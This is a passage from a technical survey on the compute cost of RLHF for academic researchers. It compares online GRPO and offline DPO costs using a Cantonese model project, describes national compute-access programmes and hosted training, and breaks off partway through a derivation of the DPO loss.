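seeds per method. Kazakov and Javat's three full-training runs had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, although three runs give only a rough estimate. At that spread, a five-point gap takes about 19 seeds per method. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, two seeds would do.

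In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends at least three seeds and a 20–30% buffer for failures, and expects the first one to three runs to fail. Testing can also take longer than people plan for. When Verma trained a model to use a search tool, a training step took about 50 seconds but a full test took 68 minutes. Testing too often can add 40–70% to the total time.

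In *Chasing Compute*, a summary of their research on computing resources, Hao, Huang and colleagues note that people rarely acknowledge the cost of failed experiments.

### The cost of CantoneseLLM v2

*CantoneseLLM v2* reports its failures more openly than most papers. A team based partly at Kyushu University and the Education University of Hong Kong trained two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The team did the work on a shared university cluster, and the company Votee AI paid the usage fees.

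After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the team ran GRPO in two steps, with programs computing the rewards. The table lists the H100 GPU-hours each stage used.

| Stage | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47 | 107 |
| DPO | 14 | 115 |
| GRPO on school maths, up to 4,096 tokens | 11 | 33 |
| GRPO on six kinds of task, up to 16,384 tokens | 430 | 1,223 |
| Failed GRPO attempts | – | 775 |

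GRPO took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with the failed attempts, compared with 283 for supervised fine-tuning and DPO together. Earlier training on Cantonese text took another 302 hours on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. (An appendix puts all the stages before GRPO at 327 hours, which does not match the paper's own table.)

The 8-billion-parameter model gives the fairest comparison between online and offline training, because the team updated all its weights in both. The GRPO run on school maths took 11 GPU-hours on four H100s, slightly less than DPO's 14. The GRPO run on six kinds of task took 430 GPU-hours, 31 times as much as DPO. It generated 76,800 answers instead of 19,200 and allowed each to be four times as long. Online training can therefore take little compute, but the amount depends heavily on how many answers the policy generates and how long they are. An alignment experiment with short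 chat answers should take an amount of compute closer to the school maths run, although it would also need a reward model, which neither GRPO run had.

DPO's 14 GPU-hours don't include generating its training data. The team sampled 243,400 answers from each model and had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them. Sampling from the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 31 GPU-hours, assuming roughly 1,200 tokens per answer and 2,600 tokens per second per GPU, the speed Zhao and colleagues measured for a model of this size. The sampling would take more GPU-hours than the DPO run itself, but a group can reuse the answers in every later DPO run.

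More compute did not always produce a larger gain. On a benchmark of Hong Kong knowledge and language, DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 10.2 points and GRPO added 3.6. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.3 points from DPO and 9.0 from GRPO. The two stages fixed different problems left by fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

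### Three failed attempts

All three failures came from the long GRPO run on the 30-billion-parameter model. The first attempt lasted 115 steps. Its validation reward, the main measure of progress, reached 0.492, higher than in the run that eventually succeeded. But the policy's entropy (how varied its choices are) fell by 82%, and the gradients became extremely large.

The team suspected the mismatch between the generation engine and the training software, so they turned on a correction for it. That stabilised the gradients in the second attempt, but entropy still fell by 54% over 79 steps. The third attempt ran out of memory after two steps. The fourth used a lower learning rate and a looser upper limit on how far each token's probability could rise, and completed all 300 steps.

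The failures added 63% to the cost of the successful run, about twice the 30% upper end of Verma's suggested buffer. A buffer of 20–30% makes sense for a project with many runs, because one collapsed run is a small share of the total cost. A group planning a single large run should budget for paying for it twice.

The team used more than 2,472 GPU-hours on this stage. That total leaves out debugging runs, final tests, and the roughly 97,000 answers the team generated before the long GRPO run to find out which problems the model always or never solved. Dropping those problems cut the compute needed for generation by 46%, so the check was probably worthwhile.

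The total also covers only one successful run per stage and model, with no search for better settings and no repeated seeds. The team attributes this to severe compute constraints. Its work on TPUs supports that explanation, because with 64 chips it tried eight learning rates for the 30-billion-parameter model. The group still did online training despite scarce GPUs, but the shortage made its results less certain.

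### Smaller and larger budgets

Verma reports that a GRPO run on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 28 hours on one H100. Verma describes the book's budget as one or a few GPUs, but the appendix lists two machines with eight GPUs each. Early work on the search agent, with a model of the same size, occupied the older machine, which has eight A100s, for about 44 days. If all eight were busy throughout, that work used about 8,400 GPU-hours, roughly 300 times as many as the maths run.

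Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), at Meta and Virginia Tech, used over a million GPU-hours for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters to find out whether a model that scores better after supervised fine-tuning also ends up better after reinforcement learning. They found that it often does not. In one set of Llama 3 8B models, the earlier score explained only 43% of the variation in the final one. A small group could not have done this study, because each data point is a fully trained model that took somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, including repeated testing on seven maths benchmarks.

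Kang and colleagues warn that the model which improves fastest at first may not finish best, so a group can't reliably save money by stopping every run early and comparing the results, though it can still stop a run that has clearly collapsed. They also found two measurements that take little compute and predict the final result better than the fine-tuning score does: the loss on held-out reasoning examples, and the chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeds. A small group could use these to choose a starting model before paying for any reinforcement learning.

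### The cost in dollars

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that reserving a machine with eight 80 GB A100s from Amazon for five years cost about 650,000 dollars in 2024, or 1.86 dollars per GPU-hour. The table uses that rate for all the projects. The rate is only a rough guide, because prices have changed since 2024, most of these projects used H100s, and renting for a few days usually costs more per hour than a five-year reservation.

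| Work | GPU-hours | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| One maths run, 4B model (Verma) | 28 | 52 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, fine-tuning and DPO | 283 | 530 |
| The same project, successful GRPO runs | 1,697 | 3,150 |
| The same project, GRPO with failures | 2,472 | 4,600 |
| Early search-agent work (Verma) | up to 8,448 | up to 15,700 |
| Hundreds of models (Kang and colleagues) | over 1,000,000 | over 1,860,000 |

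Buying was cheaper for anyone who could keep the machine busy. The same eight A100s cost less than 200,000 dollars, or about 0.57 dollars per GPU-hour over five years of constant use, before electricity and staff. If the machine sat idle two thirds of the time, each GPU-hour used would cost about as much as it did under the reservation.

At three times the 2024 rate, the GRPO work on CantoneseLLM v2 would still cost under $14,000. Many research grants could cover that, but only if the group can spend grant money on cloud computing.

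### How many GPUs academics can use

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their universities' machines, where a typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days.

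The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (24 GB of memory), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB). Only 10% of respondents could use H100s. For 41%, the cluster did not support multi-machine jobs, so each job had to fit on one machine. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower.

The survey is small and now more than two years old. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. People who felt short of compute may have been more likely to answer.

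Newer evidence covers far more people, but it measures the hardware reported in papers. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that stated a number of GPUs, 35.9% used one or two, 52.4% used three to eight, and 11.7% used nine or more. The median set-up had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, the same as four A100s, compared with 91 trillion in 2020.

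Only 38.5% of the papers say both which GPU model they used and how many, though about half did in 2025. Chen and colleagues recorded each paper's largest set-up but not how long the researchers used it, so an afternoon on eight GPUs counts the same as a year on them. Their sample includes industry papers, which report more powerful hardware, so the median academic group probably has the equivalent of fewer than four A100s.

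*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. The number of GPUs was not strongly linked to whether the senior author worked in academia or industry. Academics can still have less compute with the same number of GPUs, because GPUs differ in speed. An RTX 3090 performs about 70 trillion operations per second and an A100 about 310 trillion. When Hao and colleagues measured computing power instead, industry dominated the top of the range.

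Only about one in six of their papers stated a number of GPUs, so they also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. They could compare the two sources for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these, and fewer in 15%. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper, which suggests that Chen and colleagues' figures understate what projects need. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists and social media, and these included 267 academic first authors but only 36 from industry, too few for a firm comparison.

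Studies of published papers also miss the projects that nobody could afford to start. If a group wanted to run PPO on 64 GPUs but settled for DPO on two, both studies would count it as a two-GPU project. Chen and colleagues' finding that ten times as much computing power goes with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations has the same limitation. It suggests that papers with modest hardware can do well, but it doesn't account for the research that groups gave up because they lacked hardware.

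### Gaps with industry and between universities

Older research shows a wide gap between academia and industry. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference, and found that groups with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did. It also found that academic labs' share of the most compute-intensive quarter of notable models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

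A university group can download a trained model and needs compute only for the later stages of training, so the decline in large academic models matters less for RLHF. Besiroglu and colleagues saw academics publishing a growing number of papers about models that companies had released. They also name a shortage of engineers as a cause of the divide. PhD students often work alone or in small teams, without staff who know how to run large clusters, and more GPUs would not solve that.

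Resources also differ greatly between universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while it barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. Among 146 universities in the top US category for research activity, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states covered by EPSCoR, a federal programme to build research capacity, and $14.9 million elsewhere. Researchers at universities in that top category used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023.

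These figures mostly describe money, and a department's research spending covers far more than GPUs. The department survey leaves out departments that don't award PhDs, where shortages may well be worst. Allen and Taufer quote the same figures for GPUs per researcher as the 2024 survey (four GPUs and 85%), so their article does not independently confirm them.

Researchers' access to hardware can differ greatly. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey worked at an American liberal arts college whose only hardware for this work was a desktop with four RTX 3090s. Another expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. National programmes can narrow such gaps for researchers who can use them.

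### Twenty-six days on four GPUs

The 2,472 GPU-hours for CantoneseLLM v2 equal about 26 days of uninterrupted use on four H100s. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days, so the run would take up about a fifth of that time.

The whole job would take longer on four A100s, perhaps 40 to 60 days. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch would take 18 days on four A100s and eight on four H100s, but the gap is smaller in generation, where memory bandwidth matters most.

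GPU-hours are also not fully interchangeable, because a job may need many GPUs at once. DPO on the 30-billion-parameter Cantonese model ran out of memory on 16 GPUs. The team got 32 on a day of unusually good availability and finished the run in under four hours, but it never got that many again for GRPO. A researcher with only four GPUs could not have run the job in the same form, however long they waited. DPO is an offline method, so switching to offline training does not always solve a hardware problem.

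Shared clusters add waiting time. Many of them limit how long a job may run, after which the researcher has to save the model and queue again. If the work takes $W$ days, each job may last $L$ days and each wait takes $Q$ days, the total is

$$W + \lceil W/L \rceil\, Q$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of jobs. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said they were much longer before deadlines. The next table shows what would happen to the 26 days under some illustrative limits.

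| Longest job allowed | Number of jobs | Total with half-day waits | Total with two-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26 | 39 days | 78 days |
| 3 days | 9 | 30 days | 44 days |
| 7 days | 4 | 28 days | 34 days |

Saving and reloading adds a little more. Verma reports that writing hundreds of gigabytes to network storage can take over 20 minutes.

Queues also turn small mistakes into long delays. The third failed attempt on CantoneseLLM v2 lasted two steps, roughly half an hour of training, but on a busy cluster the corrected job could wait two days to start.

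Such limits delay long online runs the most. On four GPUs, DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model took under four hours, which fits into one job. The long GRPO run on the same model would take four and a half days. If each job could run for one day and had to wait two days to start, DPO would finish after a little over two days and GRPO after more than 14.

### What fits on one, four, eight and 64 GPUs

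The next table combines memory totals from the 16-byte rule with running times from actual projects. It assumes 80 GB GPUs, and the gigabyte figures cover only permanent memory. The last column gives the time to run two methods with three seeds each.

| GPUs | RLHF set-ups that should fit | A run on record | Time per run | Time for six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GRPO with LoRA, 7B policy and 7B reward model (29 GB); PPO with four 1B models (36 GB) | GRPO on maths, 4B model | 28 hours | 7 days |
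| 4 | GRPO on all weights, 7B policy and 7B reward model (140 GB); PPO with a 7B policy and 1B reward and value models (144 GB) | GRPO on school maths, 8B model, up to 4,096 tokens | 2 hours 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| 8 | PPO with four 7B models (252 GB) | GRPO on six kinds of task, 8B model, up to 16,384 tokens | 54 hours | 13 days |
| 64 | PPO with four 70B models (2,520 GB) | Reasoning training of a 14B model on H200s | – | – |

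Programs computed the rewards in all the recorded runs, so a comparable RLHF run, which also needs a reward model, would take somewhat more memory and time. PPO with four 7-billion-parameter models needs 252 GB. That would fit in the 320 GB of four GPUs but leave little room for anything else, so it is in the eight-GPU row.

One GPU can train larger models than the table lists if most of the weights stay frozen. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 for 100 GRPO steps, using LoRA and 4-bit weights, and found no clear loss of accuracy on five maths benchmarks compared with 16-bit weights. Loading such a model can take more memory than training it, because the software may start from the 16-bit version. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Verma recommends about 80 GB of free system RAM and disk space.

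The typical academic's four GPUs are therefore enough for RLHF experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, provided they are A100s or better. Four RTX 3090s have 96 GB of memory in total, so a group using them would need LoRA or offloading. PPO with four full 32-billion-parameter models needs at least 15 GPUs, which is more than were available for almost nine in ten of the 2025 papers in Chen and colleagues' sample.

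Repeating the runs is often harder than fitting one of them into memory. If each run in the 21-run study from the start of this section took as much GPU time as the 8-billion-parameter Cantonese model, and failures added 30%, the study would take about three days on four H100s with the short GRPO run. With DPO it would take a little over four days, including the time to generate the data. Even if the GPUs were never idle, it would take 122 days with the long GRPO run, almost exactly the length of the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey.

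## Programmes that give researchers compute

University researchers can apply for far more compute than a typical department owns. Britain's entry-level award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover all the GRPO work on CantoneseLLM v2, including failed runs, four times over. However, approval can take months, most awards expire, and some of the machines require changes to the usual RLHF software.

### NAIRR

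The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects US researchers to computing, data and AI models from government and companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

According to Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, but most systems don't require US citizenship. Projects must include an AI component, use their compute within 12 months and publish their results openly. Proposals are under three pages long. Reviewers assess them about once a month, successful applicants hear within three months, and getting set up on a machine takes another one to three weeks. A start-up project, which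 lasts up to three months on one system, needs only an online form, and applicants get an answer within two weeks.

The NAIRR Pilot had no upper limit on requests in 2024, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but it provided no money for the research, so a group had to pay its students from another grant. Such grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and that the success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19%.

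The National AI Research Resource pilot was short of hardware in its first months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that projects could use about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours in total (a node is one machine, often with several GPUs). Summit, a supercomputer due to close that October, provided 87.5% of the computing capacity. NSF's director said at the time that reviewers had rated 50 projects positively but the pilot lacked the resources for them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

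The hardware has since improved. Dahan's list for January 2026 includes five systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs, although these also serve other research. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million H100 hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). However, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and NVIDIA were all "on pause" as partners.

Alignment has become less prominent among the NAIRR Pilot's priorities. Its first call for proposals, in *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, emphasised safe and trustworthy AI, including ways to make sure that models act in line with societal values. By 2026 the pilot had six focus areas. The closest match to alignment was "interpretability, security and trust", which shared one area with AI for scientific discovery. AI projects outside the focus areas can still apply, but they have lower priority.

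In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the money to buy or operate hardware for research projects. The center will build a single web portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that own the machines. This should make existing GPUs easier to get and use, but it won't add more.

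### ACCESS

ACCESS is NSF's older programme for sharing supercomputers, and it accepts projects from any field. Project leaders must be affiliated with a US institution and have an institutional email address, according to ACCESS's *Important update* (2025). These requirements exclude independent alignment researchers. Graduate students at some universities, including Michigan, can qualify, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*.

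The three smaller tiers give researchers 400,000, 1.5 million or 3 million credits to exchange for time on a particular machine. A credit is worth about one hour on one processor core, and a GPU-hour takes more credits. In Dahan's example for a university course, half an A100 on the Jetstream2 system uses 32 units an hour. If one credit converts to one unit there, a full A100 uses 64 credits an hour, and the tiers provide about 6,250, 23,400 and 46,900 A100-hours.

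ACCESS gives researchers half their credits at first and the rest after they submit a progress report. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* warns that the owner of a machine can also refuse a credit exchange if the machine is too busy. The Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management*, from an astronomy team that once requested 5,000 GPU-hours, advises other users that ACCESS prefers not to hand out very large amounts of one resource at once.

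Larger projects enter a competition called Maximize. In the round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects, an average of about 44,000 each (ACCESS, 2024). The average project received 90% of what it asked for. Some projects probably used only CPUs, so the average for those that used GPUs may be higher.

The NSF award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. A student starting a PhD now can't count on the same system being there throughout.

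### New machines in the United States

Harvard may spend about $25 million on a cluster for the whole university, though the figure is not final, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The cluster would have roughly as many GPUs as Harvard's Kempner Institute, which has 1,144, at a cost of about $22,000 per GPU. Kempner currently limits each user to 16 GPUs at once, four times what a typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. The institute's co-director described demand at Harvard as "essentially infinite".

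In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). Split equally among them, the money would buy each hub about 450 GPUs at Harvard's price, but the programme also has to pay for training people to use them. In October, more than 14 universities across ten states, mostly in the Southeast, formed a separate consortium to share large computing systems (Albertson, 2026, *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*).

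Georgia Tech's Nexus supercomputer opened the same month with $20 million from NSF. Georgia Tech (2026) announced that at least 90% of the machine's capacity will go to researchers across the country through ACCESS. Nexus will also contribute to NAIRR.

The largest of these investments, more than 13 times what Harvard may spend, is a $334 million grant from the charity Schmidt Sciences to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. It will fund a system called Garnet, which NCSA (2026) expects to launch in mid-2027. NCSA says Garnet will serve researchers around the world, with some time reserved for Illinois. The grant pays for a broad range of science, so alignment projects will have to compete with fields such as astrophysics and climate research.

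### Britain, Canada and Europe

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers free time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and Dawn, a smaller one in Cambridge. The easiest route for academics is Gateway, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours for use within three months, enough to run about five GPUs continuously (UKRI, the national research funder, 2025). A staff member does a light review of each application, and access begins within two months of applying.

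Larger projects have had to wait for occasional calls. The latest, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, out of a total of 8 million, according to UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026). Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and UKRI used partial randomisation to choose among those that scored well enough. UKRI gave priority to AI for science, including fusion, materials and medical research. An alignment project would have had to fit under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software tools.

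These rules leave a gap for academics, because a project that needs 20,000 GPU-hours is too big for Gateway and too small for the open call. Britain has a route that offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours, but only small and medium-sized companies can use it, as Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* shows. Companies also want far more compute than the system can provide. Start-ups applied for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months through a separate scheme, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

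Canada allocates compute on its national systems once a year. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 applications for 2025–26 and had 19,475 "reference GPU units" to distribute. It counts an H100 as about 12 units, so the total equals roughly 1,600 H100s, or 14 million H100-hours. An equal share for every applicant would be about 20,000 H100-hours, although many need few GPUs or none.

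The European Union's AI Factories combine publicly funded supercomputers with support staff. When they opened in 2025, their fastest access routes were for companies, and academics applied through separate scientific calls. National centres also run competitions for computing time, and IT4Innovations, the Czech supercomputing centre, holds one three times a year, as described in its *Open Access Competition*.

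The table compares the main routes for academics in the United States and Britain.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Wait for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | Enough for tests | Up to 3 months | About 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research | No fixed limit | 12 months | Up to 3 months, plus 1–3 weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | About 44,000 on average | 1 year | 2 months after the deadline |
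| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 2 months |
| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 5 weeks or more after the deadline |

### How many online projects an award covers

A 21-run comparison with short answers, like the school maths run on the 8-billion-parameter Cantonese model, takes about 300 GPU-hours if failures add 30%. The GRPO work on CantoneseLLM v2 took 2,472 GPU-hours, and a 21-run comparison with answers of up to 16,384 tokens takes about 11,700 GPU-hours.

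| Award | GPU-hours | Short-answer comparisons | Projects like CantoneseLLM v2 | Long-answer comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, smallest tier | 6,250 | 21 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 | 33 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Equal share in Canada | 20,000 | 67 | 8 | 1.7 |
| ACCESS Maximize, average | 44,000 | 147 | 18 | 3.8 |
| AI open access call, minimum | 50,000 | 167 | 20 | 4.3 |
| AI open access call, maximum | 1,400,000 | 4,667 | 566 | 120 |

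The project figures are for H100s, so the first row overstates how many projects the allocation covers. The same work might take one and a half to two times as long on A100s, and the smallest ACCESS tier would then cover only one project like CantoneseLLM v2. RLHF also needs a reward model, which adds some time to every run.

Even with those corrections, one entry-level award is enough for most small online studies. Only the long-answer comparison needs more, and a Gateway award nearly covers it. Academics in the United States, Britain and Canada without their own GPUs can therefore often get enough GPU-hours for online RLHF, if they can wait and their project fits the rules.

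### Problems in practice

A NAIRR research project can take up to 16 weeks from application to first use, almost as long as the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey (123 days). A group that applies only when it needs the GPUs may therefore miss a conference deadline. Start-up awards and Gateway are quicker, but they provide access for only three months, which is shorter than the median project.

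Reviewers also want evidence that the request is realistic. Dahan advises applicants to show their calculations, base them on test runs, and demonstrate experience at a similar scale. This is hard for a group with no GPUs to test on, especially for online RLHF, where answer lengths can change during training and runs can collapse. Start-up awards exist partly to solve this problem. A sensible plan is to use one to measure how much compute a short run uses, then include a margin for failed runs in the main request.

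Multi-week runs have to be able to resume after interruptions. UKRI limits how fast projects in its open call can use their hours, and it can pause them to make room for urgent national work. Shared clusters also commonly have job limits and queues. A group that regularly saves the policy and its optimiser state loses little progress when a run is interrupted.

National supercomputers are well suited to jobs that need several GPUs at once, because they are built with fast connections between machines. Cloud systems vary more. Jetstream2, for example, offers fractions of a GPU, which are useful for testing a reward model but not for training four large models together.

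Software can be a bigger obstacle than the number of GPUs. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, but most RLHF libraries support NVIDIA's chips first. Isambard-AI pairs NVIDIA GPUs with Arm processors, so some prebuilt software packages need rebuilding. NAIRR also offers less common chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq, though CSET notes that one of the Groq systems is for running models, not training them. An ordinary NVIDIA system is a better choice for an alignment researcher without an engineer, even if the queue is longer.

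### Why credits for querying models are not enough

Some programmes give researchers credits for using a company's finished models. NAIRR, for example, includes credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models (UCR Research Computing, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, 2026). Researchers can use these credits to send prompts and read the answers, but not to compute gradients or change the weights, both of which online RLHF requires after every batch.

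Researchers can use API credits to have a company's model score answers in place of a reward model, but they still need hardware to train the policy. The scores may change if the company updates its model during the project.

Query credits are more useful for offline methods, where a strong model has to score the answers only once, as in the DPO stage of CantoneseLLM v2. A programme that gives researchers query credits but few GPU-hours therefore makes offline work cheaper but does little for online training.

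### Support for alignment research

A few funders support alignment or safety work directly, so applicants don't have to present it as something else. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, opened a cluster of 256 A100s to safety researchers for free. If it ran constantly, the cluster would provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, over a quarter of the GPU-hours allocated to Britain's open call. Its servers have fast connections to one another, so it can also run jobs too large for one eight-GPU server.

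The UK government's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing credits from Amazon. Unlike support from NAIRR or AIRR, these grants can also pay for an engineer, which may help a group more than extra GPU-hours if nobody there has run a large training job.

Chip and cloud companies also run programmes for academics. NVIDIA gives researchers hardware or cloud time, and Amazon's Build on Trainium programme, announced in 2024, offers $110 million in credits for the company's own AI chips. Groups that accept these credits may have to adapt their training code to Amazon's chips.

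Academic groups often combine many of these sources. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly at the University of Washington tested when online training can teach a model something new, such as reproducing an exact film quote. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only A100 and L40S GPUs. They thank more than a dozen funders, including NSF, Amazon, several charities and the Tinker research grants. A researcher at a less well-connected university might struggle to find as many.

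### Hosted training

Tinker is a paid service from Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the LoRA experiments described earlier. It launched in October 2025. The researcher's program runs on an ordinary computer, and Tinker does the heavy computation on the company's GPUs. One step of online training works like this:

1. The program sends prompts, and Tinker generates answers with the current policy.
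2. The program scores the answers, using the researcher's own code or reward model.
3. The program calculates the advantages and sends them back with the answers, and Tinker computes the gradients.
4. The program tells Tinker to update the weights.

This removes most of the difficulties described so far. The researcher doesn't have to fit the policy into memory, connect several GPUs, install a generation engine or wait for a cluster to free up. A small reward model can run on a single consumer card alongside the program.

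The researcher still controls the prompts, the reward, the algorithm and the data, which are what matter most in many alignment experiments. They can also read every rollout and download the trained adapter. The company controls the hardware, the numerical details and the list of available models. If it withdraws a model, other researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on the same service.

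Tinker trains LoRA adapters rather than all the weights, so experiments on it can't settle questions about full training. It returns token probabilities but not the model's internal activations. To study how a policy's internal representations change as it learns to exploit a reward, a researcher would have to save adapters during training and load them into the open base model on their own GPU. PPO is also hard to implement on Tinker because it needs a value model, which GRPO and RLOO don't.

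Users pay by the token. In late 2025 Tinker charged about $0.40 per million tokens for generating answers with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the same again for training on them. The long Cantonese GRPO run generated 76,800 answers of up to 16,384 tokens, so it would cost at most

$$76{,}800 \times 16{,}384 \times \frac{\$0.80}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$1{,}007$$

Renting GPUs for the same run would cost about $800 at the 2024 rate of $1.86 per GPU-hour. Few answers reach the limit, so Tinker might well be cheaper. A KL penalty adds a little to the cost because the reference model also has to process the answers.

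Tinker's research grants started at $5,000 in credits when they were announced in 2025. That would pay for at least four long runs, or two full 21-run comparisons with short answers. A 21-run comparison with long answers could cost up to $27,500, including failures, because Tinker also charges for the tokens in runs that collapse.

Hosted training looks like the easiest option for a small group that wants to run online RLHF with LoRA. The group pays a provider to handle the hardware and engineering, and short experiments cost little. The 85% of surveyed academics with no cloud computing budget would still need a grant or free credits.

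### Who uses national resources

According to Allen and Taufer, universities in the top US category for research activity used about three quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared systems from 2014 to 2023 and had about 71% of the users. Their time per user was therefore only about 1.2 times as high as at other institutions, so most of the concentration comes from who gets onto the systems.

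This doesn't prove the allocation process is unfair, because those universities also employ a large share of the people who need supercomputers. But applicants do better if they have run similar jobs before, and large universities are more likely to have staff who can help with the proposal and the software. Allen and Taufer add that researchers with heavy teaching loads have less time to apply.

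The figures end just before the NAIRR pilot began. The pilot's start-up route was designed for people with little access to compute. Swarthmore's *NAIRR Pilot* (2026), a guide for staff at the small American college, calls applying through this route "straightforward" and notes that colleges of its size historically lacked access to leading AI resources. It is less clear whether many such colleges have used the route, since NSF's headline count of teams and states doesn't show how much compute each kind of institution received.

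## What offline methods save and what they lose

DPO trains on a fixed set of compared answers, so it avoids generating new ones, which takes up much of the time in online training. Recent experiments differ on how much quality is lost. In one, DPO achieved about half the improvement of online training, and in another it did equally well. The loss seems to depend largely on how good the reward model is and how far the policy moves from its starting point.

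### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. The derivation, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in full, starts from the same objective as PPO: the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any prompt $x$, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

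$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, use the formula to replace $r$ in the objective, which then becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy therefore shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with a high reward. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$ makes that answer 7.4 times as likely as the other.

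Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ answers of 100 tokens. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the difference into that loss, and writing the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

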